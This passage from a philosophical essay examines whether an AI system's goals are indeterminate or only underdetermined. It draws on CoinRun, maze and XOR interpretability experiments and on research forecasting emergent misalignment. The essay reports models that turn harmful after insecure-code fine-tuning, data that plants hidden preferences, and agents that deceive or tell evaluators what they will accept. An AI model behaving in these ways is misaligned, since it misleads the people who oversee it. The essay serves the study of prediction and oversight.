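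The first premise is true only if forecasts have no other basis, such as the record of similar systems or an understanding of how the network computes its outputs. It is most plausible for cases like Arvan's examples. Nobody can test a model's first hour in control of a power grid under real conditions in advance, and people who expect it to go well usually say that the model is honest or wants to help, which attributes a goal to it. If forecasts rest only partly on goals, then at most they are weaker than developers think.

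The second premise depends on a link between truth and usefulness, but a false model can be useful. Sailors navigated for centuries by treating the stars as lights on a turning sphere, although no such sphere exists. A defender can answer that such models work only while the pattern they summarize continues, and that it may not continue in a new situation. To trust the model there, we want a cause of the pattern that will still be operating. The premise also depends on what kind of fact is required. A goal reductionist will say that the agent's pattern of behavior, including behavior nobody has observed yet, is sufficient.

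The argument depends most on the third premise. Arvan's time-limited functions don't support it, because a system that will lie after midnight differs in fact from one that won't. The premise has to hold even for the widest of the four bodies of fact. It also has to hold between goals that call for different actions in the new situation, so Quine's proof with stand-in objects doesn't support it either.

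Alien content supports a variant of this premise, that every goal the developers can state is false of the system. There would still be facts about the system's goals, but the developers could not state them. Together with the first two premises, the variant would therefore undermine their forecasts just as thoroughly, until someone learned the words for those goals.

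## Whether behavior in new situations can be predicted

According to the indeterminacy argument, forecasts of an AI system's behavior in new situations have no basis, so that behavior is unpredictable in principle. "Unpredictable in principle" can mean at least three things:

- No fact: nothing settles what the system will do, so a forecast has nothing to be right or wrong about.
- No evidence: there is a fact about what the system will do, but the evidence from training cannot reveal it.
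- No help from goals: people can find out what the system will do, but not by attributing a goal to it.

For the delivery robot on its first day in the hotel, "no fact" would mean that nothing settles whether it will turn toward the fire exit. "No evidence" would mean that something settles this, but the robot's record in the offices doesn't show which way it will turn. "No help from goals" would mean that an engineer could work out the answer by calculating how the weights process a camera image, but not from the statement that the robot wants to reach docks.

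### What the weights fix

The "no fact" reading does not follow from semantic indeterminacy. A network with fixed weights turns an input into an output by arithmetic. Some systems add a random draw. A language model, for example, gives every possible next word-piece a probability, and a program then picks one at random and adds it to the text. The whole process has the form

output = *f*(*w*, *s*, *r*)

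where *w* is the weights, *s* the situation and *r* the random draws. No term in this formula stands for the meaning of an internal state. Two philosophers can disagree about what a state in the CoinRun network represents, and they will still get the same action probabilities when they feed it the same screen.

The "no fact" reading conflicts with the argument's third premise, that no fact settles which candidate goal a system has. That premise has to hold with all the non-semantic facts fixed, and these include what the network would output in every situation. Anyone who accepts the premise therefore accepts that there is a fact about the behavior.

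Random draws complicate this only slightly. If they come from a truly random physical source, there may be no fact today about tomorrow's output, only a probability. But a lottery machine is unpredictable in the same way, and its unpredictability has nothing to do with meaning.

Memory and continued learning make more of a difference in practice. A system with memory needs another term in the formula, *m*, for whatever it has stored so far. In a system that keeps learning, the weights themselves change:

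new weights = *g*(old weights, experience, random draws)

How such a system will behave in a year depends on what it experiences in the meantime, which nobody knows. However, those experiences and the rule that changes its weights are also non-semantic facts.

People's interpretations can affect how a system learns. Suppose developers read a state as "honesty" and leave the network alone, although they would have retrained it if they had read the state as "honesty until midnight". The system's future then depends on how the developers read the state, but not on whether their reading is correct, because they would leave the network alone either way.

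Semantic indeterminacy could affect one kind of forecast, the kind that describes behavior partly in terms of the system's beliefs. "The system will lie about the valve" is such a forecast, whereas "The system will print 'The valve is closed'" is only about the text it will output. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest agent as one that accurately reports its beliefs. If no fact settles what a system believes about the valve, then there may be no fact that would make a forecast of its honesty correct, even if everyone knows which sentence it will print. The indeterminacy would not affect forecasts of what the operators will do when they read the sentence, or of whether the pipe will burst.

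### What training evidence leaves open

The "no evidence" reading has much better support. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Developers can check its answers about those measurements but not about sunshine, which no instrument recorded. Training might produce an agent that reports its beliefs or one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would accept as true. The two earn the same reward as long as the evaluators make no mistakes in training.

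They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is *certain* to produce the honest agent, even when the feedback is perfect. The theorem does not establish how often a given strategy would fail. They also assume that the agent has beliefs, which it either reports or doesn't, so the theorem is a result about underdetermination.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an observer can infer about an agent's decisions in a new environment. The paper makes four main assumptions. The agent acts as if guided by a model of causes and effects. This model is grounded, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its model. The observer can see the utility the agent is maximizing.

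Their running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Their probabilities for the training environment work out as follows.

| | Good blood pressure (40% of patients) | Other patients (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A helps | all | one in three |
| Treatment B helps | half | one in three |

Suppose the AI moves to a clinic where every patient also takes a drug that produces good blood pressure. To predict which treatment it will prefer, an observer can rely on the training data for the 40% of patients who would have had good blood pressure without the drug. They contribute 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to A's average advantage. The training data do not show how the treatments work on the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The AI might expect A to help all of them and B none, or the reverse. Its estimate of A's overall advantage could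 be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so it might choose either treatment.

In simple cases like this one, the observer can be sure that the AI will prefer A if

*p* × (*a* − *b*) > 1 − *p*

where *p* is the share of training patients who already met the new condition, and *a* and *b* are the success rates of the two treatments among them. With *p* = 0.4, the left side is 0.2 and the right side 0.6, so the condition fails. With *p* = 0.9, the two sides are 0.45 and 0.1, and the observer can rule out B. The less the new environment differs from training, the more an observer can predict. But Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that learns only that something in its environment has changed, and not how. In that case the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data were.

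This is a worst-case result. It shows that for each treatment, some model compatible with the data would favor it, but not how likely training is to produce either model. That likelihood depends on inductive bias, which the result's assumptions leave out.

The result is also a problem for the indeterminacy argument. The observer in the example knows the AI's goal exactly but still can't predict its choice, because the observer doesn't know what the AI believes about the new clinic. So even when an AI has a definite goal and we identify it correctly, we may not be able to predict what the AI will do.

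Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned to maximize something other than the utility the observer sees. The observer can infer nothing about its choices in new environments if the two are unrelated, and only a little if they are correlated. Suppose at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the observed measure are also healthy by the AI's own measure. Then the AI's estimate of A's advantage in the new clinic is at least −0.64, compared with a lower bound of −1 if the measures were unrelated and −0.4 if they were the same.

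### Preferences in a maze

Developers usually know more than the observer in these theorems, because they have seen how similar systems turned out. The maze experiments by Brown and Young show how much this can help. They trained small networks to find objects in 8-by-8 mazes. Each object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, which made 12 kinds. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step, up to a limit of 200 steps.

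The researchers trained 12 agents, one for each object, for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. This gave them 108 agents, including the 12 originals.

In the tests, each maze contained two objects. The researchers added a new color, green, and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 mazes with each pair. Training had never rewarded these agents for choosing one object over another, so they might have behaved erratically. Instead, most of their choices fitted a simple ranking. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, such that

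probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the data and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs.

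This figure shows that the agent's preferences are orderly. It does not by itself show that training evidence predicts behavior in new situations, because the scores come from the agent's choices in other new situations. It also concerns which object the agent reaches more often over 100 mazes, not what the agent will do in a particular maze.

The agents' preferences did reflect their training, however. Features of the first goal object often remained valuable to an agent after the second stage of training, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the new feature in the second stage became less valuable than it otherwise would have.

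Brown and Young then built a model called latent policy gradients that forecasts an agent's preferences from a description of its training. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for the value of each color and each shape, and simulates how training changes them. An object's value is the sum of its color and shape values. Training on an object raises both values until their sum reaches a target, and the value of the more noticeable feature rises more.

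As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the target value is 4 and a shape gains three times as much as a color.

| Training | Cross | Ring | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Red crosses, then red rings | 3 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Red rings only | 0 | 3 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, a red ring is already worth 1 because it is red. Training adds the 3 points needed to reach the target, 2.25 to the ring shape and 0.75 to the color. Crosses keep their value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. In a maze with a red cross and a red ring, this agent would value the cross at 4.75 and the ring at 4. It would choose the cross about 68% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded it only for rings.

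The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 adjustable settings, which Brown and Young fitted to a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting second object in the maze. It predicted preferences better than the alternatives they tried, including for kinds of training they had left out of the fitting. For example, a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the preferences of agents with two. This is modest evidence that even a system that keeps learning can change in predictable ways. A version that used only the latest goal did worse, but one that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model. The order noticeably affected some agents, so the full model may not capture that effect properly.

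These forecasts don't require a settled account of what the agents' goals are about. An agent that scores crosses highly may be responding to crosses, to diagonal strokes or to some pattern that has no name. As long as these readings pick out the same objects, the agent's score for each object is the same on all of them. The readings would predict different behavior in a test with a diagonal stroke that wasn't part of a cross, and the researchers could add such a test.

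The experiments used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with one random seed per agent and at most two stages of training. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits objects defined by a color and a shape. The relevant features are harder to identify for a goal such as "be honest with the user".

### Language models that changed unexpectedly

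Results from language models are less orderly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had taken models already trained to be safe and trained them further to write computer code with security flaws. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident.

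*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Misalignment increased on all six tests the researchers used. It rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, and 13.4 on their own alignment test. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families tested.

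The effect does not appear in every model, though. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an earlier study that did not find it in one version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The effect also seems fairly easy to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training an affected GPT model on a small number of correct answers suppressed it, even when those answers came from a different subject.

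These results show that developers can fail to foresee a broad change in behavior. Such changes may still be foreseeable, and in 2026 several teams tried to forecast them before training.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used texts that look harmless but make a model develop a preference, for example for pandas, when trained on them. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o's reading of the texts detected the danger. The researchers ran the texts through a copy of the model that had not yet trained on them and averaged its internal activity. They then added this average to the model's activity while asking it questions such as what its favorite animal was. The table shows how often a version of Qwen3 named each favorite.

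| Preference hidden in the data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but badly underestimates the change, and the New York City forecast has the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, so the method would probably do worse on data whose effect nobody had measured.

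Li and colleagues forecast which questions would get harmful answers. Using the model from before the harmful training, they measured how far its internal activity for each question lay from its average activity for the training data. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after the training. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, and for each model they reported the layer of the network with the best result. The correlation would probably be weaker across individual questions.

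*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) predicted scores for individual questions, also from activity before training. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, but fitting the predictor required scores from models that had already undergone the training.

The broadest test is by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. They wrote more than 5,000 forecasting questions about 17 language models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception or flattering the user. Each question asks whether training a particular model on a particular dataset will significantly increase one kind of failure. They reserved the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, so forecasters had to extrapolate to both stronger models and new data.

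Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. The researchers scored forecasters by how often they gave a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to a case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behavior scored 0.448, no better than chance.

The best method scored 0.801. It combines how often the failure has followed training in other cases, how coherently the data push toward it, how broadly they push toward misbehavior in general, and how often the model already shows the failure. About 22% of the test cases involved an increase, and forecasting 22% for every case would have given an average squared error of about 0.17. The method's error was 0.134, about a fifth lower.

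Chen and colleagues tested only further training on datasets of 1,000 example answers and measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious training examples, models usually improved on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

Most of these methods don't attribute a goal to the model. They compare patterns of activity or rely on how often a failure has occurred before. Chen's team asks another AI system whether the data would instill a trait, but a trait such as flattery need not be a goal, and the method doesn't determine what the model's internal states mean. Much of the current work on language models may therefore get no help from goals. But that is a poor reason to call the models' behavior unpredictable, because people can use other evidence.

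It does count against the first premise of the indeterminacy argument, that forecasts for new situations depend on attributing a goal to the model. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that all these forecasts concern averages over everyday questions. To predict what a model will do in its first hour controlling a power grid, people may still have little to use except a description of it as honest or helpful. The question is then whether that description has to be true in some deeper sense, or whether it is enough that it usually predicts well.

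### Whether a pattern needs a further fact

Daniel Dennett's work suggests that semantic indeterminacy adds nothing to underdetermination. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarizes his intentional stance as the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. On this view, we can say only how well the system fits a description in terms of beliefs and desires.

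Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) makes this sound less subjective. For Dennett, a pattern is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it, if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of them. The description can contain errors and still be useful. By this standard, the preferences in the mazes are a real pattern. A complete record for one agent has 276 entries, one for each pair, while the ranking has only 24 scores, although it gets about one held-out pair in ten wrong.

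Bellot and colleagues, drawing on Dennett, give the similar example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate how bears might act as the climate changes, and they can use it without first establishing that the bear's brain contains the sentence "cold makes food scarce".

Dennett accepted that two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same creature, and even make different predictions about it, and that there might be no deeper fact about which beliefs were real. This is possible because a description can be useful despite some errors, and two descriptions can be wrong in different places. "Go right" and "go right, with a weak preference for coins" could both be useful descriptions of a CoinRun agent. If they disagree about a level, running the agent will show which prediction was correct there, but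 one correct prediction wouldn't show that the description behind it is the agent's real goal.

This is a problem for the second and third premises of the indeterminacy argument. The second is that a goal attribution requires a fact that makes it true, and the third is that there is no such fact. If a pattern in behavior counts as such a fact, the third premise is false wherever the pattern clearly favors one candidate. If a pattern doesn't count, the second premise looks false, because people have made successful forecasts using attributions that rest only on a pattern. To defend the argument, someone would have to identify a kind of fact that behavior doesn't supply but that forecasts require.

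The best candidate is a fact about why the pattern will continue in new situations, such as a real goal inside the system. It is reasonable to demand an explanation, but it need not be about goal content. The latent policy gradient model explains the maze agents' preferences by the way training rewards features. For a particular network, the weights and computations might explain why a pattern will hold, even if several accounts of what they represent fit equally well. A definite goal also doesn't guarantee a forecast. In the medical example, the AI could still choose either treatment, depending on its beliefs about the new clinic.

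Dennett's account offers less reassurance about errors. Li and colleagues took eight questions and added one or a few random word-pieces to the end of each, which left the content largely unchanged. They did this 200 times and scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The average score for the same question varied by 51.5 to 74.1 points across the four models they report, depending on the pieces added. Distance from the training data had predicted differences between questions well, but it hardly predicted these changes. A more detailed measure did better, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but the researchers had fitted it to the harmfulness of the trained models' answers to other questions.

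Someone who describes such a model as "usually helpful" treats these swings as noise. A biologist who wants to know roughly when bears will hibernate can ignore exceptions, but a developer whose system might cause most of its harm in a few rare cases has to predict them too. A goal that fits the system's usual behavior may not help her do that.

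## Whether a network's internals settle its goal

Testing the CoinRun agent on more levels will not settle whether it seeks the right-hand end of the level or seeks coins but takes them to be at the right-hand end. But a developer can also examine the network itself. She can read every number in it, overwrite some of them while it runs, and see what the agent does differently. Researchers call this overwriting an intervention.

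If the two descriptions predict different effects for some intervention, the goal is underdetermined, even if it takes years to find that intervention. If they predict the same effects for every possible intervention, the goal may be indeterminate, but the agent's history and surroundings, which belong to the widest of the four bodies of fact, might still determine which description is correct.

### A mouse with an editable map

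In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside one of the mouse-and-cheese networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. This network's training mazes had the cheese within a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner.

The researchers collected 5,239 test mazes in which the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner because the paths to them diverge at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A statistical model that used only three distances, such as the distance between the cheese and the corner, predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers accounted for walking distance, as if seeing cheese nearby attracted the mouse. They concluded that the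 network pursues "multiple context-dependent goals", since the same weights send the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and toward the corner in others, in a partly predictable way.

They then looked at the network's activity about halfway through its computation, where it consists of 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In eleven channels, the high numbers appeared where the cheese was. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The mouse's most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the mouse mainly by carrying the position of the cheese, although they also carry a little other information.

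In one intervention, the researchers changed a single number out of 32,768, setting one point in one channel to a high value. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This did not always work, especially when the chosen point was far from the mouse's usual route to the corner. They scored each edit by the typical probability of each step on the direct path to the chosen point. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other, undiscovered ways of tracking cheese.

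Looking inside the network helped here. Editing the cheese channels made a large difference, and it should have made none if the mouse found cheese only by bumping into it on the way to the corner. One might suspect that from the mouse's behavior alone, and the CoinRun agent seems to collect most of its coins in much the same way.

It is less clear what the edit changes. Mini and colleagues describe it as giving the network a new target, but one could equally say that the mouse still wants cheese and now has a false belief about where it is. Another of their experiments fits this second description rather well. They measured the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted it while the network ran. This often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

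A further intervention might separate the two descriptions. If the edit creates a belief about cheese, it should also affect anything else in the network that depends on where the cheese is, such as an estimate of future reward. But if the channels affect only the mouse's next move, there is nothing more to test, and "believes that cheese is there" and "wants to go there" describe the same state.

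The number of goals may be similarly open. The researchers could weaken the mouse's attraction to the cheese and strengthen its attraction to the corner at the same time, without either change interfering with the other. This is good evidence of two separable mechanisms. It is hard to see how any experiment could settle whether they amount to two goals or to one goal that weighs cheese against corner, but someone who knew how the mechanisms combine would not be missing a fact about the mouse.

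### Too many explanations of one small network

The maze researchers knew what cheese looked like and could search for channels that matched it. They did not have to show that no other account of the network would pass their tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many accounts would pass, and chose a network small enough to count them all. It had two inputs and two layers of three neurons each, the units that hold the network's intermediate results. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

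They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they tried to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and counted the combinations of readings that fit the neurons' activity. There were 535.8 combinations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that might hold each algorithm's intermediate results. In the standard test, a researcher runs the network on one input, records the activity of the chosen neurons, and pastes it in while the network processes another input. She then makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks that the two outputs agree. The team found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

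When the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. But training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is roughly what Bergman would expect if richer processing narrows the range of possible contents.

Whether these counts strongly support indeterminacy depends on whether the rival explanations disagree about any intervention. We can check this for another XOR network of the same size, because Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one of its circuits. In some of these readings, a neuron in the second layer receives two signals. The first is off only when both of the network's inputs are on, and the second is on only when both inputs are off. In one reading, the neuron is an OR gate, which is on if either signal is on. In another, it just copies the first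 signal.

| Network's inputs | First signal | Second signal | Neuron as OR gate | Neuron as copy of first signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never occurs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Like plus and quus, the readings differ in a case that has never come up. Unlike Kripke's sceptic, however, an engineer can create that case by setting the first signal low and the second high. She can then check whether the neuron's activity is above or below the cut-off between 0 and 1.

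Some readings on the list conflict more sharply. On one reading, the output neuron reverses the signal from one second-layer neuron and ignores the other. On another, it copies the signal from the neuron ignored in the first reading. Changing one of these two neurons while holding the other fixed would show which reading is wrong, or that both are wrong because the output depends a little on each neuron.

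Some of the remaining variety comes from classifying each neuron's activity as either on or off. One first-layer neuron has three levels of activity, depending on whether neither, one or both of the inputs are on. It looks like one kind of gate if the cut-off is below the middle level and another kind if the cut-off is above it. A researcher who reports all three levels doesn't have to choose between the two gates.

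Also, some explanations that count as incompatible don't exclude one another. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a result that passes from the first layer to the second is present in both, and swapping it in either layer can change the output. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without this showing where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

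The researchers ask whether an explanation needs to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. The lack of a unique explanation is also less worrying for questions about goals. In all of the thousands of explanations, the network computes XOR, and they differ only in how it does so. Similarly, two networks, or two accounts of one network, can differ in how the agent works out its next step even when the agent's goal is the same.

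### When the map does the work

Larger networks spread information over many neurons, so looking for an algorithm's variables in single neurons often fails. Researchers therefore recombine the neurons' activity with a mathematical function called an alignment map, and look for the variables in the result. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this search always succeeds if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. Any algorithm for the task then counts as the one the network implements.

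The theorem has five assumptions:

- One could in principle list the possible inputs one by one.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions help explain why the theorem holds. If a layer preserves the whole input, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the layer's activity, and from that the value each of the algorithm's variables would have. If every output has some pattern of activity that leads to it, the map can turn the result of any swap into a pattern that produces the algorithm's answer. The network itself then needs to do almost none of the algorithm's computation.

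In practice the maps were even more powerful than the theorem suggests. The team tested language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model must supply "Juana". With a complicated map, the team's simple algorithm for this task passed 100% of the swaps in untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear maps, which can only rotate the space of activity, came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model, and they tracked the model's actual progress much more closely.

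We can apply the theorem to CoinRun if we suppose that its assumptions hold there. The theorem does not cover an algorithm that goes to wherever the coin is, because that algorithm's moves differ from the network's in the random-coin levels. But two other algorithms produce the same moves in every level. One looks for the right-hand end and goes there. The other looks for a coin, always concludes that the coin is at the right-hand end, and goes there. With unrestricted maps, the network would count as implementing both, so the method would fail to decide between the two descriptions that behavior leaves open.

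That does not make the choice between them indeterminate, because a map that can fit every explanation is poor evidence for any one of them. Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on sentences with some names, and it failed on sentences with other names because it had memorized facts about particular names. A map that had found something the model uses should still work when Juana is replaced with Maria, so testing on new inputs can eliminate many of the spurious explanations.

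The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues call their result a dilemma because they see no principled reason for that limit, and a network might store some information nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that do this after being trained to repeat sequences. It also reports that nobody had yet found a clear example in a pretrained large language model, so the limit is a reasonable working assumption for such models, though it could fail for a future one.

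A follow-up shows that even linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule, which no English speaker follows, that a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one. They found a linear map under which a language model appeared to follow this rule. Swapping the supposed gender variable shifted the model's preference between "is" and "are". The model has one direction of activity that tracks the subject's gender and an unrelated one that affects the verb. The map combined the two, so swapping in a different gender also affected the verb.

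Their other example is harder to recognize as a mistake. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. The researchers found a map that seemed to locate this carried digit in Meta's Llama 3.1, and swapping it changed the answer by ten, as it should. If the model used that part of its activity to add, removing it ought to ruin many sums that need a carry. But accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as when they removed parts chosen at random. The researchers treat this as strong evidence that the model doesn't use that part to add, but not as proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

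In CoinRun, one could make the same mistake by combining a state that registers the coin's position with a state that makes the character turn. Swapping the combined state would send the agent to the coin, making it look as if the agent had wanted coins all along. A removal test might expose the error. The rival explanations again predict different results for an intervention, so this is a case of underdetermination. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that more than one map can match the same network to the same algorithm. This is a reason to run more tests, but it does not show that we will run out of them.

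### Natural properties

Suppose a researcher has run every test on the CoinRun network. In the part that chooses moves, she has found a single state that responds to the right-hand end of the level, ignores coins and drives the character forward. She has found no separate record of where coins are, though the mouse network's channels may have held such a record for cheese. Most people would now say that the agent seeks the right-hand end. Someone could still maintain that the state means "coin over there" and is nearly always wrong in the new levels. Both interpretations now give the same predictions for every intervention. Philosophers have proposed ways to choose between such interpretations.

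David Lewis proposed one in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that some properties are more natural than others, in that things which share them really resemble each other. Mass and electric charge are among the most natural, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of the most natural ones. If several interpretations fit a person's behavior equally well, the correct one is the one that assigns her the more natural contents. She therefore means plus rather than quus, and green rather than grue. This is so even if she never thinks about naturalness, so the sceptic cannot reply by reinterpreting her thoughts about it.

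The rule easily rules out "right, then coin", which has a longer definition than "right" and a pointless switch after 1,000 steps. It is less decisive between "coin" and "right". If we measure naturalness in physical terms, the rule favors "right". A direction on a screen is fairly easy to define spatially, but a CoinRun coin is a patch of colored pixels that a program treats in a special way, and a definition in terms of mass and charge would be enormous. But perhaps we should measure naturalness inside the game, where a coin is one of a few basic kinds of object and "right" is one direction of movement. The two are then about equally natural, and Lewis's rule doesn't specify which scale to use for an agent that has never encountered anything outside the game.

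An interpreter may also want to avoid attributing silly beliefs, as Lewis thought she should. This favors "right" more clearly, because the agent runs past coins in plain view, and anyone who calls it a coin-seeker has to say it is making a mistake it can't correct. The verdict then comes from assuming that the agent is reasonable, which is easier to defend for a person than for a network that may have no beliefs.

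Naturalness cannot outweigh a test result, because Lewis's rule applies only among candidates that fit the facts equally well. Yellow is the category people would pick out, but that does not mean the maze agents that responded to brightness in the green grid were seeking yellow things.

### What training selected for

The other proposal is to look at why training produced the state. Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) discusses functions and goals in systems that learn. Cappelen and Dever illustrate the appeal to history with a bank whose network gives a customer a credit score of 550. Nothing in the numbers the network computes marks the output as a credit score. The bank explains that the same untrained program, given different data, could have learned to assess people's political affiliation. On this view, 550 is a credit score because training adjusted the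 network until its outputs matched the scores of human credit assessors.

In CoinRun, this approach seems to give the answer "coin", much as the delivery robot's history seemed to favor docks. Training strengthened the agent's habit of going right because it led to coins. If someone had moved a coin during training, the agent would have received no reward for reaching the right-hand end without it. The state that drives the agent to the right therefore has the function of getting it to coins. An agent that runs past a coin is malfunctioning, much as, on some accounts of Fodor's example, a frog malfunctions when it swallows a pellet.

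However, nobody moved the coin in the original training. The agent always went right and always found the coin there, so both facts help explain why the habit survived. The claim that training selected for coins and not for reaching the right-hand end relies on what the reward program *would* have done in levels that never occurred. There is a fact about what the program would have done, but it is less obvious that a reward the agent never received can determine the agent's goal.

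Two developers can end up with identical networks if their reward programs give the same rewards throughout training. Suppose one program rewards touching the coin and the other rewards reaching the end of the level, where the coin always is during training. On the selection view, one agent wants coins and the other wants to reach the end of the level, even though both would act the same way in every possible situation and respond the same way to every intervention.

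A supporter can accept this. Two identical pieces of metal may be a key and a paperweight if people made them for different purposes, and only the key is defective when it fails to open the door. On this view, though, an agent's goal depends on something outside the agent that no longer affects it. Someone who uses "goal" for whatever now drives the agent will prefer "right" as the goal of both networks, and the history of the reward program gives her no reason to change her mind.

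More varied training would reduce the disagreement. When a few training levels had the coin in a random place, an agent that always went right would sometimes have missed the reward. Going right and getting the coin then contributed differently to the agent's success, so the training history favors "coin" without appeal to levels that never occurred. Agents trained on these levels also went for coins much more reliably, so the facts about selection and the facts about what drives the agent agree.

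For the original agent, the appeal to selection favors "coin", while naturalness leans toward "right" if it favors either. If one of these proposals is the correct theory of content for machines, the agent's goal is settled. Otherwise, the goal is indeterminate between two descriptions of a mechanism that we have assumed the researcher fully understands. Cappelen and Dever accept that choosing among theories of meaning for AI systems requires a further standard, and more measurements of the CoinRun network would not provide one.

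## Whether an unfixed goal changes what developers should do

Suppose researchers have run every test they can think of on a CoinRun agent, and two descriptions of its goal still fit all the results. Their colleagues must decide whether to release it. What the colleagues stand to gain or lose determines whether it should matter to them that the goal is unfixed and not merely unknown.

### The price of a test

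Let releasing the agent be worth +10 if it collects coins in use and −100 if it runs right past them. Keeping it in the laboratory is worth 0. The developers are 95% confident that it will collect coins, so releasing it at once has an expected value of

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

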